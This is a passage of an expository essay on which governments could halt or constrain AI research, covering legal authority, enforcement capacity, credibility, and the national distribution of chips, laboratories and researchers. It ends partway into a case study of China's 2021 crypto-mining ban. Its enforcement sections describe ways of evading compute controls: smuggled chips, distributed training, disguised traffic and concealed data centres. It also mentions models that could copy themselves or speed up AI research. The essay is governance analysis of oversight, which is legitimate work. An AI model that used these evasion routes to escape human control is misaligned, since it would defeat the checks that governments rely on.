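# Which states could halt or constrain AI research, and how that capacity is distributed among governments

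## What it means for a state to be able to halt AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) research means designing, building and testing computer systems that perform tasks that would require intelligence in a person. Private companies carry out most of the advanced work, chiefly in the United States and China. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter urging laboratories to stop training the largest systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" the development of automated AI. Such appeals presuppose a government that could act on them. Which governments have the legal power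 and practical means to stop AI research on their own territory? What would a stop by one of them achieve if other countries with the laboratories, chips, researchers and money to produce advanced AI carried on?

Any government can pass a law against AI research, but its ability to halt the research depends on what people in laboratories do once the law is in force. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for an international ban, says roughly that governments already hold the power to ban dangerous technology, and cites chemical weapons as a precedent. This is right as a statement about sovereignty, but it settles little about whether a ban would stop the research.

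Political scientists who study Latin America have long worked on this gap. Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo (2019), in *Understanding Institutional Weakness*, measure the strength of a rule by the difference it makes. Call the outcome without the rule *po* and the outcome with it *io*. Strength is then the distance between them:

*S* = *io* − *po*

They considered a relative measure, the share of its stated goal that a rule achieves, but preferred the absolute one because the relative measure overstates the strength of rules that require very little. Everyone would obey a ban on training AI systems larger than anyone plans to build, but its strength would be zero because it would change nothing. A demanding ban can also have zero strength if people ignore it and officials let them, or if each new government rewrites it to suit itself.

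A halt is a binding order that stops a defined class of AI work. Licences, limits on scale and compulsory delays constrain the work without halting it. The class an order covers matters because AI research consists of several activities, and a state could stop one while the rest continued.

### From idea to working model

Most advanced AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Researchers begin by testing designs for the network and methods for adjusting its weights in small experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages that follow. Workers collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the developer feeds these data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the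 weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, which takes less computing but a lot of human labour. Finally, the developer adds filters and other software and puts the system to use. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

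Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training and inference both use compute, the computing power that chips supply. Engineers measure the scale of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, it took.

A state could intervene at four places in this process.

A state could stop people from publishing and experimenting with ideas. This work is the hardest to detect, since a promising method may begin as a few pages of mathematics and a test on a handful of chips. But better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed limit on compute becomes less effective as methods improve. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore acknowledges that a halt may have to cover progress in algorithms.

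Large training runs are easier to target because they need many chips. The same paper treats compute as the main point of intervention. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states prohibit training above a set amount of compute, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and verify one another's compliance. The restricted research would include work on distributed training, which spreads a run over separate sites, making it harder to detect. But a limit that applied only to pre-training would miss much of current progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use.

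A state can also intervene at a third point, release, when a developer sells access to a model or publishes its weights, which lets anyone run or alter it. An order against release keeps a model from the public, as the United States government's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models did for a time, but the developer may still use the model in its own research and train the next one.

If a dangerous model already exists, a ban on training comes too late, and the state has to control the model's use, or inference. *The Closing Window* mentions that a state could detect forbidden workloads, such as the development of biological weapons, or verify that chips run only approved models. It judges both so difficult that never training the dangerous model would be far easier.

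### Legal authority and administrative reach

Legal authority is the power, under a state's own law, to forbid AI research with an order that would survive a challenge in court. A state can be sovereign and still have no official who holds this power. In 2023 Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a reply to the open letter calling for one, argued that no federal or state body in the United States had clear authority to order such a moratorium, and that companies would sue immediately whether an agency or Congress imposed it. This is compatible with the claim that governments can ban dangerous technologies, because a legislature may be able to create an authority that no existing agency has, within constitutional limits.

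Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. The survey covers systems already in operation, which is a narrower subject than research. The low count shows that lawmakers have so far prepared little for a stop, but a government may still be able to order one under its general powers over trade, security or emergencies.

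Administrative reach is the practical ability to find AI research, inspect it, stop it and punish those who continue. It differs from the power to order a halt, a distinction classically drawn by the sociologist Michael Mann in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power is the range of actions a ruling elite can take "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Infrastructural power is the capacity to penetrate society and "to implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who could have anyone at hand beheaded, but whose subjects were fairly safe once out of her sight. A modern tax office is the reverse case, with far more limited powers but the reach to take tax from almost every salary before the employee is paid.

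Mann treats the two as independent dimensions, which yields four types of state.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal, as in medieval Europe | Bureaucratic, as in today's capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial, as in ancient Rome | Authoritarian, as (approximately) in the Soviet Union |

Administrative reach is infrastructural power applied to one industry. Legal authority matches despotic power less closely, because a parliament can acquire complete authority over AI research through a year of hearings and bargaining without exercising any despotic power. Despotic power lets a state order a halt sooner.

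Two of Mann's remarks are reasons to avoid quick guesses about which states could halt AI research. He thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural penetration in return for despotic power, and that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. An autocratic government may therefore be less able to carry out its decisions than its freedom to make them suggests. Mann also observed that capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and weaker groups but feeble against dominant ones. A state's ability to trace every employee's wages therefore doesn't show that it could shut down the main project of its richest companies.

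Reach depends on the people subject to the order as well as on the state. Brinks and colleagues cite Prohibition in the United States, where a strong state spent heavily on enforcement but people went on making and drinking alcohol. They also describe a French law of 2000 that required parties to field equal numbers of male and female candidates or pay a fine. The larger parties could afford the fine and paid it, so officials enforced the law without achieving its aim. An AI company that expected a new model to earn billions might also choose to pay a fine rather than comply.

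How much reach a state needs depends on the research it wants to stop. Brookings argued in 2023 that violations of a moratorium would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power are "readily accessible" and have countless innocent uses. This argument is persuasive for small experiments but much less so for the largest training runs, because each one needs so many chips.

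### Why a halt must also be credible

A credible halt is one that a state can order, enforce and sustain, and that others have reason to believe will last. If a government with both the authority and the reach stopped all large training runs, its companies would have to decide whether to disband their teams or keep them waiting, and rival governments would have to decide whether to follow. Both decisions would depend on whether they expected the order to still stand in a year or two.

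Economists have studied the same problem in kings' promises to repay loans. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, start from the observation that a rule has different effects when the sovereign can easily revise it than when he cannot. In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year. When the year ended he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders waited until 1628 for repayment. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan and could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent by the 1730s. A government with less freedom could borrow far more because people believed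 its promises. North and Weingast concede that the data on the wider economy were too sparse for a major test of their thesis, so the argument rests mainly on one country's debt.

A ruler could also earn the same trust through a record of good behaviour. North and Weingast found this rare, because war put the ruler's survival in doubt, and a ruler who may not survive cares little about future lenders. A government that had halted its own AI research, and then feared that a rival was about to gain a military advantage from AI, would have a similar reason to break its word.

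By this argument, constitutional limits make a halt to AI research both harder to impose and harder to reverse. A leader who can ban the research overnight by decree can lift the ban the same way, and everyone knows it. Where a ban requires a statute that can survive in court, it will come late or perhaps never, because the independent judges who made the Crown's promises believable did so by protecting private property, which includes laboratories. Once passed, however, the statute can be repealed only with the same approvals, so a slow government's halt is more durable, up to a point. Officials can still stop enforcing the law without a vote in the legislature, a practice that Brinks and colleagues, following the political scientist Alisha Holland, call forbearance. A temporary ban is also weaker because companies and rivals can plan for the day it ends.

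### Three invented states

A small state with no laboratories could have full legal authority to ban advanced AI research, and everyone there might obey the ban. By the measure of Brinks and colleagues, the ban would still have no strength, because the outcome would be the same without it. Their example is a resolution that Alabama's voters adopted in 2014 to keep out foreign laws that conflicted with citizens' rights. Its main target was Sharia law, which Alabama was very unlikely to adopt anyway. The small state's ban could still come to matter if a company driven out of another country wanted to build a data centre there. Until that happened, nobody would know whether the state could enforce it.

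The size of a country's AI research base indicates how much a halt there would matter, but it is poor evidence that the government could impose one. A state could have several leading laboratories and no power over them. Its courts might strike down every order, or the orders might stand but go unenforced because the ministry has no inspectors and relies on what the companies choose to report.

The third state closes every private laboratory within a week but keeps a secret military programme running. Its authority and reach over companies are beyond doubt, but whether it has halted AI research depends on which class of work the order covers. Research continues on its territory outside the private sector, and may even speed up if the programme takes over the idle chips and hires the staff. Other governments that suspect this have little reason to stop their own work. Reach over private firms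 does not help here, because the state would have to inspect itself, and outsiders would believe the result only if a court, a legislature, a foreign inspectorate or another body independent of the programme could examine it. The supplement *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* accordingly says that the treaties it favours would forbid governments as well as companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

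### Capacity, willingness and borders

Whether a government could halt AI research is a separate question from whether it wants to. *The Closing Window* frames capacity as whether major governments could impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further development at the frontier (the most capable level reached so far) posed unacceptable risks. A government may have this capacity while doing everything it can to speed up the research.

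A state's ability to halt AI research and its willingness to do so are easier to define separately than to tell apart in evidence. When a law goes unenforced, an observer often cannot tell whether officials were unable to act or chose not to. According to Brinks and colleagues, Brazil had well-drafted laws against deforestation and the capacity to enforce them, but its governments often declined to use the political capital this required. Capacity also takes years to build, so the inspectors a state has today depend on what earlier governments wanted. A state that has never wanted to halt AI research has probably trained nobody to do it, and would still lack trained staff if it suddenly changed its mind.

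Legal authority and administrative reach are also powers over people and machines within a state's own borders. Brookings noted that an American moratorium would have no force in other countries. To affect work abroad, a state needs other instruments, such as treaties, sanctions or export controls, which require a government licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons. Countries do not hold these instruments in proportion to the number of AI laboratories they have. A country that has no advanced AI developer, but makes a machine that every chip factory needs, could do more to slow research abroad than at home.

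## How AI laboratories, chips and researchers are spread among countries

The United States has most of the world's AI chips, the developers of the most capable models and more AI specialists than any other country. China is second on most measures and ahead on a few, such as the number of research papers. The size of the US lead varies by measure.

### Where the chips stand

The newest estimate comes from *Geopolitics of AI*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in October 2026. *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate that about 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18 per cent in all other countries. One weakness is that the method depends on honest declarations. For 2024–25, for example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server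 imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

In an earlier count of clusters, large groups of chips wired together to work on the same task, Epoch AI found about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China as of May 2025. To build the dataset, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025) searched company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and the web for systems on a single campus with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. They found about 500 dating from 2019 or later, which they think make up only 10 to 20 per cent of existing capacity, but they consider the split between countries broadly representative. Their data also cover about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs.

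The October estimate counts chips going into a country, whatever the size of the site that houses them. The cluster count adds up known large sites, some of them older than 2022. Because the methods differ, China's share of 15 per cent in one and 10 per cent in the other is poor evidence of a decline. Both methods put the American share near three-quarters, which makes that figure more reliable.

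China's share is less certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese cluster figures as a lower bound on China's total capacity, because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The figures don't set a lower bound on China's share, however, because the same count also misses most American capacity. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reported a much higher figure from a Chinese government research institute, 26 per cent of the world's computing power. That figure seems to cover computing power of every kind, so it doesn't contradict the others.

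Counting data centres is a worse way to compare countries than any of these methods. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey, lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. Germany ranks above China on this count, although Pilz and colleagues describe Germany's role in AI supercomputing as marginal. The survey warns that such counts ignore size. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest.

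All these shares could change quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The world's total stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A chip can be located in Malaysia, owned by an American company and used to train a Chinese model. A country's share of computing power therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is measured by location, ownership or use.

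Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, equal in computing capacity to five million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the leading American companies.

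The 71 per cent that these five companies own is close to the 72 per cent that went to the United States only by coincidence. The companies have data centres abroad, and other owners, such as Elon Musk's xAI, have chips in the United States. The ownership figures come from company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates. The conversion into H100-equivalents uses each chip's maximum rated speed, which can differ from its performance in practice.

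Owners often rent their chips to others. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), most frontier developers do not own the chips they use for training and inference. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic had perhaps a million or more, mostly from Amazon and Google, and has since agreed to rent a whole data centre from its competitor xAI.

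Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers, scientific models and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. This estimate is less certain than the figures on ownership, because nobody outside Google knows exactly how it divides its chips between its own researchers and its customers. These laboratories' share is likely to rise, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry.

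China's share of the world's compute varies considerably depending on whether one counts ownership, location or use. Chinese companies own about 5 per cent, and about 10 per cent has gone to Chinese territory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organisations can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and computing rented abroad, or 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million. The 90 per cent range is 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9 to 24 per cent. ChinaTalk's second, independent estimate, based on the compute that China's models would need, was nearly the same. These shares rest on different data, so definitions may not account for all of the difference between them. But renting clearly matters. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast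 Asia.

### Laboratories and their models

The *AI Index* counts notable models, which Epoch AI's staff select for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for being highly cited. In 2025 the United States produced 50, China 30 and South Korea 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom produced one each. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so one model can count for several countries. The hand-picked list is not exhaustive, and it can include models that are far from the frontier.

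Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and a few companies made most of those. OpenAI had 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5. Among the other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Tsinghua University had the most, with four each, followed by ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai with three each and MiniMax with two. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens in China. The counts fit that description fairly well, although Alibaba, with nearly as many models as Google, could also be called a champion.

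### How far Chinese models are behind

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has come from the United States. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Other estimates from 2026 are similar in size but disagree about the trend. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap, and that the Center may have a political agenda. Britain's AI Security Institute thought the gap was shrinking. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US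 Faster Than Before*, the institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on the tasks it tested, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

By November 2026 the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put it at up to nine months, and reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for the best public American model and 47 for the best Chinese one. Part of the difference may come from a recent change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the index.

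A lag measured in months is less precise than it sounds, because developers release models at intervals. Suppose the best American model scores 50 in January, the next one scores 60 in July, and a Chinese model scores 55 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind if the lag is counted from the January model, which it has passed, but two months behind if counted from the July model, which it has not reached. A straight line between the American scores reaches 55 in April, which gives a lag of five months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes these options and prefers to fit smooth lines to the data.

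Headlines about a gap that has almost vanished usually rest on percentages. The *AI Index* reported that the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, gives the ratings as 1,503 and 1,464. Arena's ratings work like those of chess players, so only the difference between them matters. Under the standard formula, where *d* is the difference, the chance that a user prefers the higher-rated model is

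*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With *d* = 39, the American model would win about 56 comparisons in 100, a modest lead. The 2.7 per cent figure is meaningless, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it to 1.6 per cent without changing any user's preference.

Percentages on ordinary tests are less arbitrary but can still mislead. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that in October 2026 a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst found a gap of 3 per cent on LiveBench, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. A month later, the best Chinese model was 28 per cent below the best American one in the Artificial Analysis scores. When two models nearly master a test, their scores can't differ much, even if they can differ widely on harder tasks. The estimates of the gap in months are more useful for comparing national research bases, and most of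 them fall between four and nine months.

### Money

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, more than 20 times the $12.4 billion that Heffernan gives as China's disclosed total. This comparison overstates the American advantage because it leaves out the state-backed funds that also finance Chinese AI.

Spending on equipment is a better guide to how much each country's companies can build, and the ratio is smaller for spending. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection of about $764 billion in capital spending by five American companies in 2026, against about $102 billion by Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, a ratio of about 7.5 to one. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

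### Researchers

The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, though Switzerland and Singapore have the most per person. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. Those already there may stay for decades.

Publications give a rough idea of where AI research happens. China produced 17.8 per cent of the world's AI papers in 2024 and received 20.6 per cent of citations, compared with 7.6 and 12.6 per cent for the United States. The United States still had more of the 100 most-cited papers, with 46 to China's 41, but its lead was smaller than in 2021, when it had 64 and China had 33. China's lead is largest in patents. It accounted for 74.2 per cent of AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, but the *AI Index* judges American patents to have more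 impact.

Papers are a less reliable guide to frontier AI research than they used to be. The companies with the most capable models now disclose the least about them, and the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 did not release their training code. An engineer who improves training methods at OpenAI or Anthropic may publish nothing. Publication counts therefore probably understate the share of frontier research done in the United States, though nobody can say by how much.

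### Countries after the first two

South Korea has the clearest claim to third place among countries that develop AI models. LG AI Research made four of the country's five notable models of 2025, and South Korea leads the world in AI patents per person. Investors have proposed building a data centre there by 2028 with up to three gigawatts of power.

The United Kingdom's count of one notable model understates its research, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but the *AI Index* lists its work under Google in the count by organisation. Britain has many skilled researchers but little computing capacity, and its largest laboratory belongs to an American company. France has its own developer, Mistral, and a planned one-gigawatt campus that would house nearly 500,000 chips in its first phase. Canada, where researchers in Toronto and Montreal did much of the early work on modern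 neural networks, had one notable model and 337 data centres of all kinds.

Japan was among the leading countries in traditional supercomputing but has only a marginal share of the AI clusters that Pilz and colleagues counted. Israel is important mainly for its engineers. Nvidia employs thousands of them, many of whom joined when it bought the Israeli networking company Mellanox in 2020.

The Gulf states and India plan to build a lot of computing capacity relative to the size of their AI laboratories. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates began work on a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about a sixth of the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of that year. The Emirati company G42 is to build it and run it with several American companies, and OpenAI is to use one gigawatt. Much of the compute in the Emirates would then serve American developers.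 In Saudi Arabia, the AI company Humain plans up to 500 megawatts, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips, and DataVolt plans a campus of 1.5 gigawatts. In India, Reliance Industries is building a one-gigawatt data centre at Jamnagar. Epoch AI listed all of these projects as planned rather than operating in 2025, and its estimates of their computing power are very rough.

The table brings these figures together. A dash means that no comparable figure is available.

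| Country | AI compute | Leading laboratories, with notable models in 2025 | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 72% by location since 2022; five companies own 71% of the world total | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta; 50 models | Largest number of any country; 46 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024 |
| China | About 10% by location; just over 5% by ownership; about 14% by use | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance, MiniMax; 30 models | Most papers and citations; 41 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024 |
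| South Korea | Three-gigawatt site proposed | LG AI Research; 5 models | Most AI patents per person |
| United Kingdom | Marginal share of large clusters | Google DeepMind (American-owned); 1 model | – |
| France | Marginal share of large clusters; one-gigawatt campus planned | Mistral; 1 model | – |
| Canada | – | 1 model | Early centre of neural-network research |
| Japan | Marginal share of large clusters | – | – |
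| Israel | – | – | Thousands of Nvidia engineers |
| United Arab Emirates | Five-gigawatt campus planned, largely for American companies | – | – |
| Saudi Arabia | Two gigawatts planned by Humain and DataVolt | – | – |
| India | One-gigawatt site planned | – | – |
| Switzerland and Singapore | – | – | Most AI researchers and developers per person |

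## What a government must be able to do to enforce a ban

A government that bans a class of AI research has to define the forbidden work, find it, inspect it, stop it and deter people from starting again. How hard this is depends largely on the scale of the work. A data centre with 100,000 chips is easier to find than a rack of 100, and a researcher with a new idea is harder to find than either.

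### Defining the forbidden work

A limit on training compute is the easiest definition to write, because an inspector can calculate the FLOPs of a training run from four numbers:

*C* = *N* × *s* × *u* × *t*

The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's maximum speed in operations per second, the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand H100 chips, each rated at about 10^15 operations per second and working at 40 per cent of that speed, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. A hundred such chips would need almost 25 years to do the same. A limit slightly below 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore restrict the large data centre without affecting the small cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists this ease of measurement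 among the reasons to regulate chips rather than data, algorithms or finished models, which people can easily copy and share.

A limit on models' abilities, such as the ability to copy themselves to new machines without help, would address governments' worries more directly. But developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before they train it, so officials might not discover a violation until the dangerous model existed.

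Ideas are the hardest part of a ban to define. One recent advance, FlashAttention, rearranges a common calculation to suit the design of AI chips. Another, called mixture of experts, uses only part of the network for each word. Methods like these can make both harmless and dangerous models cheaper, so an official would have to judge mathematical research by how other people might later use it. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett proposes restricting research that increases general-purpose capabilities, but he leaves the exact scope open.

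### Finding it

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likens the power consumption of one AI chip to that of an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips therefore uses as much electricity as a small city. It needs large transmission lines, which almost always run above ground, and satellites can identify it. Putting the chips inside a mountain would hide the building, but not the energy supply. By the supplement's rough calculation, a site with its own diesel generators would need about one tanker of fuel a day for 10,000 chips and 20 a day for 200,000. The writers campaign for a ban and call their ideas a first draft, but their point about electricity is hard to dispute.

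A factory could easily conceal the power use of a hundred chips, which is about that of a hundred homes, so a government would have to trace the chips through sales records. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, grades enforcement methods by technological readiness. Tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors gets the highest grade, which means that no technical obstacle remains. Location tracking built into the chips gets the lowest grade because it had no working prototype in 2025. Because smuggled chips may leave no records, Barnett suggests that governments limit how many chips small buyers can purchase directly. These buyers could rent computing from large data centres instead.

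To find a researcher with an idea, a government would have to monitor people. The If Anyone Builds It supplement estimates that hundreds or the low thousands of people can improve frontier algorithms, based on the staff of the leading companies. It acknowledges that a broader definition would give a much higher number, since the world has tens of millions of software engineers. If the low estimate is right, officials could interview these people regularly, and others would notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. The 2025 paper gives tracking key researchers its highest grade, but that grade covers only the technology, and the practice would be intolerable or unlawful in many countries.

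### Inspecting it and stopping it

An inspector can easily see that a large data centre contains AI chips, but not whether they are training a model or running one. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis consider site-wide controls ready to use, including switches that disable chips, limits on the connections between chips, and outside measurements that indicate the type of work. Monitoring by software or by devices in the chips could show the work in more detail, but the three authors give it their lowest grade. According to Barnett, such mechanisms had early prototypes by 2026 but still could not withstand attacks by a state.

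If inspectors trust none of these methods, the government can cut power to the chips and check that it stays off. This is crude but reliable. It also ends every harmless use of the chips, which makes the halt much more expensive and so harder to sustain.

The police can seize a small cluster like any other illegal equipment, once they know where it is. A government cannot seize an idea, but it can forbid researchers to test or publish it, for example by requiring an export licence for publication. In some countries, such a rule would raise constitutional objections.

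### Deterring a return

A large company has executives to prosecute and billions in assets to lose. Hundreds of employees would know about a secret training run, and any of them could report it if the law protected whistleblowers. The company is therefore more likely to pay a fine or move abroad than to train in secret. Owners of small clusters risk less because the police are less likely to find them.

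The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement predicts that a ban would dissuade almost all potential AI researchers, since most people don't want to break the law, and that the rest would work more slowly without funding or respectable colleagues. This is plausible for researchers who want to stay where they are, but less so for those who could take a well-paid job in a country without a ban. The supplement also suggests paying researchers to do something else, as the United States did with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

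### Why training is easier to police than inference

A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips are enough to run it. A government that wants to prevent training can therefore concentrate on large sites, but to keep anyone from using a finished model, it also has to control almost every small cluster.

Finished models are also easy to copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training produces many copies, because developers spread the weights across many chips and save intermediate versions. A developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that it had deleted every copy, which Barnett calls an unsolved problem.

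Publishing a model's weights makes control even harder. Officials can question a few partners who received the weights privately, but thousands of people in many countries may download weights posted online. A halt can prevent future open models, and the government can order a website to take down existing ones, but neither measure removes the copies people already have.

Large-scale use of a model is easier to control than small-scale use. A few chips can run one copy, but thousands of copies working together on AI research would need many chips. Barnett accepts that if a model becomes dangerous only when run with a lot of computing power, the danger may be confined to large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

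### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt. In *The Closing Window*, he lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He sorts them into four groups and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
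|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Developers defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips; governments lose track of new chip production | – |
| Limits on training | – | Distributed training; failure of restrictions on research | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer use of compute when a model runs |
| Dangerous models | – | – | Development; release; release of models that can operate without people |
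| Politics | Influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | – |

Three of the four reversible pathways are political, since a government can change its position on inspectors but can't undo the discovery of a better algorithm. Barnett also maps how one development leads to another, and eight of the other 14 can lead directly to a catastrophically dangerous model. He includes models that could greatly speed up AI research in that category. Once a model can do such research itself, restrictions on human researchers become much less effective.

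Governments could respond to distributed training by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or using their intelligence agencies. Barnett notes that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic. Frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish better methods for distributed training.

The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and some are debatable. For example, he considers the influence of AI companies reversible, but Mann thought capitalist democracies were weak against dominant groups. A deeper problem is that Barnett identifies no clear point of no return for any pathway. He concludes that governments should act early. A sceptic could object that a warning without a threshold would justify restrictions at any time. Barnett replies that his proposals, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report what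 their models can do, cost relatively little and would not halt AI research.

### How better algorithms erode a limit

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If a model needs *N*₀ chips today and the factor is *g*, then after *t* years the same capability needs

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ / *g*^*t*

This assumes that the chips and the length of the training run stay the same. The results below are for a model that needs 10,000 chips today.

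| Yearly reduction in compute | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Time until ten chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3,333 | 1,111 | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 100 | 3 years |
| 60 times | 167 | 3 | 1.7 years |

The government would therefore have to keep lowering its limit, and the sites would become harder to find. By the supplement's diesel figures, the 10,000 chips need a tanker of fuel every day. If efficiency triples each year, the same work would need a tanker about every nine days after two years. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, it would need one only every 100 days, which satellite analysts would not notice.

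Lower limits also create a political problem. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exclude small-scale computing from control, partly to protect privacy. A government that followed this advice would eventually lose control of training if algorithms kept improving. If it rejected the advice, it would have to inspect universities, small businesses and perhaps homes.

Past rates of algorithmic progress may exaggerate the problem, because they come from a period when researchers published freely and tested their ideas on ever larger clusters. A halt that ended much of this would probably slow progress too, though by how much is hard to predict. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research.

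### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China's ban on Bitcoin mining in June 2021 is a useful test of a government's ability to enforce a ban on AI research, because mining, like AI research, relies on specialised chips that use a lot of electricity. Miners' computers compete to solve a numerical puzzle by making huge numbers of guesses, and the winner receives new coins. Morris (2022) reports that the government called mining "extremely harmful" and a threat to its plans for carbon neutrality. The government faced few legal obstacles and clearly wanted the ban to work.

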